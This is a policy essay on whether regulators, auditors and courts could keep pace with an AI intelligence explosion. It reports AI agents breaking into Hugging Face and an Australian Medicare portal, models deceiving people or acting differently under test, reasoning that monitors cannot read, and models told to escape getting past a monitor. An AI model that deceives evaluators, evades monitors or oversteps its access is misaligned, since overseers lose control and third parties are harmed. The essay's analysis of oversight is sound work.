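One reply is that nobody has to give an untried system an important job. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers let them drive in somewhat harder conditions, collected data, improved the technology and repeated the process. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how far they could expand each round. If companies and regulators insist on a record of success in minor roles before they allow major ones, most failures should happen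 while the stakes are low.

The essay argues that the risks of AI come mainly from its use in the world, not its development. The July incident is evidence against that, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests and mainly involved an unreleased research model. Supporters of gradual trials could answer that OpenAI started too big. According to testimony at the Senate hearing, it launched about 10,000 agents in that one evaluation. A smaller test might have revealed the problem with less harm, so perhaps AI companies should start small in their internal work too.

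A system's record in minor roles is good evidence only if the system would behave the same way in a major one. Sometimes it behaves differently for innocent reasons. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A trial in a few hospitals can catch a mistake like that.

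A system that behaves well because it is being tested is harder to catch. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust while the test ran. Regulators exposed this in 2015, after independent researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. A capable AI might do something similar without being programmed to. At the Senate hearing, Hobbhahn said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. His testimony does not establish how often models do so, or whether they would behave well in small jobs to get bigger ones.

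Testers could copy the Volkswagen researchers and make tests indistinguishable from real use. But an AI that is better than people at spotting differences might still recognize a test, and no test can safely give a system the power that a major role would. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But Hobbhahn told senators that one OpenAI model had already reasoned partly in a form that people could not fully understand, and that researchers had no reliable solution.

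An intelligence explosion would give companies a reason to shorten or skip gradual trials even if every model were honest. If each model needed six months in minor roles and a better one came out every month, a careful company would always give its most important work to a model about six generations behind the newest. Its rivals could gain an advantage by skipping the wait. The company could instead assume that a new model was as trustworthy as its predecessors, but then it would be relying on trials of a different system.

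## What regulators can see inside AI companies

Most product law applies once a company sells a product or puts it to use. A toy maker may build dangerous prototypes as long as no child gets hold of one, because a prototype in a workshop can hurt few people. An AI model that never leaves the company can have much larger effects. An intelligence explosion would not require the company to sell its newest models, because it could use each one for research and fund the work by selling older ones. A law that applied only from the first sale might therefore take effect several model generations too late.

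Much of the information outsiders would want is already in unreleased models. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled depended on these models, including three that the company finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use is hard to see. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and rivals look for its faults. Nobody outside the company examines an internal model this way, though it may be more dangerous than the public version. Companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs.

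The law can apply before a product is sold. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before they test a drug on people, because the trial itself could hurt someone. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is a reason to treat some AI research the same way.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes it available to outsiders, but the law also covers internal use. The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the assessments every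 three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects staff who work on such risks and report concerns.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. Large developers must also register with the state and renew every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to ask. Unlike California's law, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

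The EU's AI Act is less explicit. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which could include automated researchers working inside the company. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that systems used to speed up the development of a commercial model should not qualify for the exemption. Their reading is untested, but if it is right, the Act covers the daily use of automated researchers more clearly than it covers a test like the one that led to the July break-in.

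The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show they comply with the Act, covers serious risks throughout a model's life. Signatories must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. If a model is only used internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

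Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, one of which is unclear scope. Neither American law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can move gradually from trying out a model to depending on it, with no obvious point at which it must do a review.

The rules also treat a model as a fixed product. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it could be a very different system, yet the company decides which changes are big enough to report. At today's pace of progress, quarterly summaries would eventually bring regulators up to date. If progress were ten times faster, each summary would cover what now takes two and a half years, and even New York's 72-hour deadline would span what now takes a month.

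Officials still depend on what companies tell them. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check them. Some laws let officials demand more, but officials have to know what to ask for. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let them request a model's code and weights, but its main penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which would do little to deter a company that didn't plan to release it.

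Since Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, the EU's AI Office has gained the power to enforce its requests for information, and has sent some. California has passed its laws on audit standards. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), President Trump's new AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to. But when Chan and colleagues reviewed the reporting rules in September, they found that internal AI research was still poorly covered.

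The disclosures that the state laws require are also mainly about danger, whereas an explosion is a change in speed. A company could truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe for several quarters while its research kept accelerating. Something similar has already happened under a voluntary policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

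### Which figures would reveal an explosion

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how much companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The table shows the six that seem most useful for spotting an intelligence explosion.

| Indicator | Possible sign of an explosion | Main weakness | Commercial sensitivity |
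|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a given ability | It falls much faster than before, and keeps doing so | Better data or larger training runs could be the cause | Low to moderate |
| How the company divides its computing power | Its own AI agents take a growing share compared with customers | Market demand also changes the division | High |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces staff | Dearer chips have the same effect | Moderate |
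| How researchers spend their time | They do less research themselves and more directing and checking of AI | Company priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI shapes choices about training and releasing models | Staff may understate it | High |
| What AI may do without approval | The list grows to include large training runs | Written rules may not match practice | Moderate to high |

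Companies hold nearly all of this information. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from public profiles and roughly guess computing power from published spending, but they cannot see how researchers spend their days or which decisions they leave to AI. Companies do not always have the figures either. Most track their computing costs closely, but few would know what share of AI-written work later proved faulty unless they had set up a system to record it.

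No single indicator is enough to show automation. A company's AI agents may use twice as much computing power because the company has doubled in size, but automation is a likelier explanation if customers' use has stayed the same. Outsiders could learn more if they also knew how the company divides research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this because it would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

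Even a full set of figures might give little warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that most of the indicators record automation that has already happened. They also warn that a small increase in automation could have a large effect. Suppose AI did 95% of a company's research but had to wait for people to choose each new project. Progress might not be much faster than before. If AI then learned to choose projects well, its share would rise by only five points, but research could suddenly accelerate.

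Companies might also understate automation to avoid government intervention. The paper therefore recommends that independent organisations check the figures and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive ones, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

### What outsiders have managed to learn

METR's study of Anthropic is the best public example of such a check. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested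 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a doubling.

An earlier review by METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised a staff survey for its February risk report. Nobody could have noticed this mistake from the summary alone, which is all that officials in California and New York are entitled to see.

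The public version of METR's November study has the same problem. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. According to METR, Anthropic said the missing details might help its rivals move faster. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports.

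Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what caused the speed-up could show rivals how to achieve it and make the risks worse. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, but a much weaker one to showing officials the evidence confidentially.

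The Medicare case concerns simpler information, namely whether something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July break-in a day after noticing it.

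Stricter deadlines might not have helped Australia. California's and New York's laws require companies to report to state officials, and California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. A deadline also has no effect until the company notices the incident. A break-in is one of the easier failures to discover because the victim is outside the company and can check its own records. If an AI system quietly sabotaged its own company's research, there would be no outside victim to do that.

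### When the company cannot see either

Even regulators with all of a company's records would depend on the company's ability to monitor its own models. One of the main methods is reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Recent models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models also more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

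The institute instructed the models to escape, so its results measure what they can do, not how often they would try. It also found that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that relationship holds, faster progress in pretraining would leave companies less time to find a replacement for visible reasoning.

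Automation could also make research easier to inspect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. An inspector at a largely automated laboratory might have a better record of what happened than any inspector has had before. But the record would be far too long for people to read, so the inspector would have to trust an AI to search it.

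### Inspectors, examiners and auditors

Regulators in older industries have had to deal with secretive companies too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, under a programme it began in the late 1970s and expanded after the accident at Three Mile Island. These government employees work at the plant every day, where they visit the control room, read logs, attend meetings and watch tests. The operator must let them move about as freely as its own staff, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

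Inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The resident inspectors had not recognised the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the operator postpone a shutdown for inspection, partly because the operator had given it misleading information.

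Bank examiners' work is closer to inspecting AI research, because most of what they check is information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assigns teams year-round to the largest American national banks. They can examine any of a bank's affairs, question its officers under oath and read its internal documents. Their findings stay confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. They can also tell a bank to fix a problem, and the agency can issue a legal order if the bank refuses. These powers work only if officials use them firmly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

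In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act make AI companies publish safety plans, but nobody verifies that the companies follow them. He thinks this is roughly like making Walmart publish its income with no auditors to verify the figure. In finance, a private body writes the accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and private auditors do most of the work of checking that companies follow them. Ball roughly estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

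The obvious weakness is that the company pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron had kept huge debts out of its accounts, and it collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring them.

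Chan and colleagues suggest placing accredited auditors or government evaluators inside certain AI companies, and cite the nuclear and banking agencies as models. Like a resident inspector, an embedded evaluator would have a desk and a staff pass, and could access unreleased models without an appointment. The evaluator could see how the company divided its computing power that week and whether it had given AI agents new permissions. Binding evaluators to confidentiality, as bank examiners are, would largely address McCandlish's worry about rivals, provided that evaluators could still report everything to officials.

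Permanent access matters more as progress speeds up. METR's study took about 11 weeks, which at ten times today's pace would be enough time for more than two years' worth of progress. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) already rates periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessments of one model at its release. Resident evaluators would not have to wait for the next assessment, but they could still only warn people, so somebody else would need the authority to act.

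AI evaluators also lack the settled methods of accountants. Tests often fail to predict how a model will behave outside the test, according to researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators depend on the companies for access and may have conflicts of interest. An embedded evaluator could avoid some of these problems by watching real work. Many of the relevant questions, such as how much computing power AI agents use, are also closer to accounting than to predicting behaviour.

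### What the companies have promised the White House

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September borrows much of its structure from financial auditing. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive their reports. The promises cover "training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They therefore apply to models that nobody outside the companies has used, which improves on rules that start at release.

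*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before there are standards to check. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

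Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord has no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government has appointed no common auditor, and there is no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the promises into law. None of the four commitments requires a company to show an auditor's findings to the government or the public, whereas bank examiners work for the government.

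Government evaluators could make up for some of this, but their own independence is in doubt. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI is supposed to be independent, yet officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the White House had still not published the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it completed in August. Outsiders therefore could not judge what the government was asking companies to show it.

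The accord also leaves out automated AI research, the activity that would drive an intelligence explosion. Its examples of what companies should monitor are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could do everything the accord describes without asking how fast the company's research was progressing.

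## Whether the state would still be stronger than those it regulates

A law can make a company report, pay or stop only because refusing has consequences. Officials can take the company to court, and the police can enforce the court's order. Chan and colleagues warn that such checks stop working if one actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. That actor could be a company, a branch of government or a whole country, and the state's advantages differ a great deal between these cases.

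### A company against its government

A company with the world's best AI would still depend on things a government controls. Its automated researchers would run on chips in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Officials can have the power cut off, freeze bank accounts and arrest executives. In an intelligence explosion driven by software, the AI would improve much faster than the company could build new data centres, so for the first months its chips would stay at known addresses.

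The greater danger may be that nobody gives the order to shut the company down. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers, who might include the official with the power to give that order. A government that relied on the company's AI to defend its own networks would also hesitate to switch that AI off. Even if the order were given, cutting the power would achieve little once copies of the system were running elsewhere.

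A government could make up for much of this with equally good AI from another source. A rival company's system could check the first company's claims, help officials answer its lawyers and look for weaknesses in government networks. Rivals are now close behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the best models.

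That is reassuring at today's pace. But if progress were ten times faster, a rival three months behind would be missing two and a half years' worth of today's progress. The delay might shrink, because rivals would have automated researchers too. It might also grow if the leading developer used its best model only internally, because some developers catch up through distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers), and they could not distil a model they had no access to.

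### One country against its rivals

A government cannot police laboratories in a rival country. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. But they also think capabilities might spread quickly enough to keep any country from dominating, and that progress in fields that favour defenders could make the world more stable.

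The United States had a lead of this kind in 1945, as the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of them discuss this failure. According to one, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another also attributes the failure to early Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The usual lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in the leader's advantage. An intelligence explosion would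 make a fair offer harder to design, because the leader's advantage could grow during the negotiations.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a more popular model. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, cited it as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. But the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and that it began only in 1957, more than a decade after the Second World War. Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order. In Röhrlich's account, states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

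The agency also cannot force a country to comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Hatz finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress such limits, and that many authors would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one.

A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968. According to one work Hatz reviews, it became possible because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting such weapons. Some strategists hope for a similar balance in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power could sabotage the others' AI infrastructure, which would deter any of them from trying to dominate. It would work only if a country noticed its rival's intelligence explosion in time, and research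 inside a data centre is much harder to see than a nuclear test.

Hatz concludes that the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful even though the technologies differ. Researchers have drawn from it a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, and warnings about what fails. They have also learned that governments once seriously discussed very radical plans, which makes it easier to propose such plans for AI.

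Nuclear governance is a poor template for AI, largely for the reasons in Vermeer's comparison for RAND, such as the difficulty of inspecting software. Several of the works Hatz reviews also point out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has uses throughout the economy. Others contrast the disagreement about AI's dangers with the shock of Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks people exaggerate this last difference, since several founders of the nuclear order doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading. Hatz adds that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than scholars can study it. An intelligence explosion would make this problem much worse.

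### Chips as a lever

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue governments can control chips better than data or algorithms, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues also see limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and a thief who copies a trained model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it.

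The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting access to chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. An American rule of October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for" a Chinese company but did not expressly mention renting.

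A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It applies worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In effect, a data centre needs an American licence to use advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*), and linked data centres count as one. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts using them for such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced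 Computing*, 2026).

The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told reporters that it expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China could not make up the loss. Its next flagship model might slip to the middle of 2027. Another developer, Zhipu, may have to postpone a model planned for November until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These delays are due partly to the rule and partly to American companies becoming better at blocking distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that together these pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

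Analysts are less sure about the longer term. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the gap between Chinese and leading American models will probably widen at first, but switching to Chinese chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable later. In the same report, the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether systems built on Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

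The rule is good evidence that a state can still use chips to slow a foreign competitor, but also that it can take a long time to do so. The government took three years to deal clearly with renting, and then gave existing operators 90 days to obtain licences. The rule's legal authority is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers.

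Better software would also weaken the rule. At the rate of improvement that Chan and colleagues assume, about 120 chips could do in a year what 750 do now. An explosion driven by software would also run on chips that companies already have, so a ban on new shipments might come too late. A government can act much faster against data centres on its own territory by cutting off their electricity. Chips therefore give a state more power over its own companies than over a rival's, especially when there is little time.

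### An executive against the legislature and the courts

A government with enough power to stop an AI company could also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed law that let a government slow AI research at every company except a favoured one. In the longer term, they worry that a government that automated key functions would need fewer people's consent to seize or keep power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse.

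The government might build the AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the United States will ban private companies from developing the most transformative systems and start its own project, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock, who discuss his prediction, are not convinced, but they expect some state oversight of any technology with such military importance. If Aschenbrenner is right, the main check on the developer would be whatever limits on the executive branch remained.

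A dispute in 2026 tested some of those restraints. In January the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it wanted neither, but it would not let a supplier set such limits.

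Anthropic said the department had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", a term the company said was reserved for US adversaries. It said the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to have the safeguards removed. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* explains that this law lets the White House compel a company to supply goods or services for national defence.

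The government carried out the first threat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March the government applied the label, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter seems to have been narrower. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it covered only the use of Anthropic's AI as a direct part of the department's contracts.

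The government had a reasonable argument for changing suppliers. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over Anthropic. However, this is not a reason to make a contractor stop using Anthropic's AI for unrelated work.

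The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the government's evidence "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and described the label as "unlawful retaliation". But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, let the department exclude Anthropic under a different law. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the other covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the second law does not require hostile intent. The court also considered it harmless that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion.

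Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved doubts in the government's favour because the case involved national security. The majority found the department's fear that people could die if the AI refused to cooperate during an operation reasonable. The evidence included an occasion when Anthropic's model had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed problems of this kind. The dissenting judge thought the second law requires malicious intent too.

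Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

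The courts only partly restrained the government. Judge Lin's order still blocks the wider measures, but the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. The California judgment came almost six months after the label. If progress were ten times faster, that delay would cover nearly five years' worth of progress at today's pace. Courts can suspend a measure much sooner, but judges who defer to the executive on national security might defer even more in an emergency that few of them understood.

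MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products. The department thus punished the company but did not get the unrestricted AI it had asked for. It could drop Anthropic because other American companies also sell advanced models. If an intelligence explosion had put one company far ahead, the government would have lost much more by dropping it, and would have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

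The appeals court treated an AI's possible refusal as a risk to the military. But soldiers also check the government when they refuse unlawful orders, and if AI replaced them, someone would have to decide whether it could refuse too. Letting the company decide would give it a veto over an elected government, while letting the executive decide would allow it to remove the check. A legislature could write the limits into law, but it would probably have to do so before an intelligence explosion began.

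## The case that the old lessons would still hold

Most of the problems described so far arise only if fast progress inside AI companies quickly becomes fast change everywhere else. Several writers think it would not, and some doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. If they are right, officials would still have years to watch what AI does, make rules and correct them.

### From the laboratory to the factory floor

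In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They mean that AI will affect society through the same series of steps as earlier inventions, including major ones such as electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, people start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The economy can change no faster than the slowest of these steps.

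Their main example is electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The gains came when they sent power to wherever they needed it, laid out the building around the production line, and changed how they hired and trained workers. Electricity did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that the equivalent reorganisation has not really started with AI, even among programmers, and will take decades.

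Narayanan and Kapoor say that organisations would adopt AI slowly even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A mill owner with a perfect electric motor in 1890 would still have had to work out where to put the looms, and a hospital with a brilliant AI would still have to find out which jobs to give it and who should check the results. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each industry has to go through its own trial and error, and safety rules slow this further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

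If diffusion is this slow, rules about how people use AI are fairly safe from falling behind. An agency that oversees hospitals or hiring could take years to write a rule, even if the models improved every week, because hospitals and employers would also take years to adopt the improvements.

The argument is much weaker for harms that don't depend on adoption. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad". But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any customer having to change a habit. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can also do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They separate their claim about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, from their claim about misuse, which depends on whether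 attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, where a sudden lead might matter most.

An intelligence explosion would also need very few adopters. If a handful of AI companies reorganised their own research around AI, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not matter. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that many software companies had gone within about a year from talking about AI writing nearly all their code to having it do so. He finds the results reassuring because the companies still needed programmers, released software only moderately faster, and did not clearly improve it for users. Writing code was evidently not the main bottleneck. Still, these firms changed a central part of their work in about a year, and AI companies have stronger reasons than most to do the same with research.

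Narayanan now allows for an exception. In the 2026 keynote he called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September he wrote that people stay in control partly because they still do the work between the tasks that AI can take over, and that fully automated AI research could change this. He still expects the economic effects to be slow, because the obstacles to them lie outside the laboratory. So he is more confident that the lessons of history apply to jobs and products than he is that people would keep control of AI research.

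### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

A company that wanted to change the physical world overnight would first have to find out what works. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that this takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. A brilliant chemist can choose better experiments but still has to wait for a week-long reaction to finish. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012.

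Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, calculates how much intelligence could help. Imagine a researcher with a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r would work. Luuk represents intelligence by β, the chance that the researcher goes straight to the best idea. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the growth model.) Otherwise the researcher picks an idea at random, which works with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore:

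β + (1 − β) × r

Intelligence affects which idea the researcher tests, but not how long the test takes. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. If half of all ideas work, their chances of success are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligence makes discoveries only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in ten works, the chances are 19% and 91%, and it is 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two βs.

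Luuk then simulated such searches. The agents looked for improvements that affected one another's value, and some discoveries became possible only after others. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of intelligence. Agents with a β of 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as agents with a β of 0.1, which was within the calculated limit.

The speed of testing mattered more. In the scenarios meant to resemble physical research, each test took 100 times as long as in the digital ones, so even an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 900 units of time, compared with about nine. By these figures, an ordinary agent with fast tests would finish roughly ten times faster than a perfect agent with slow ones.

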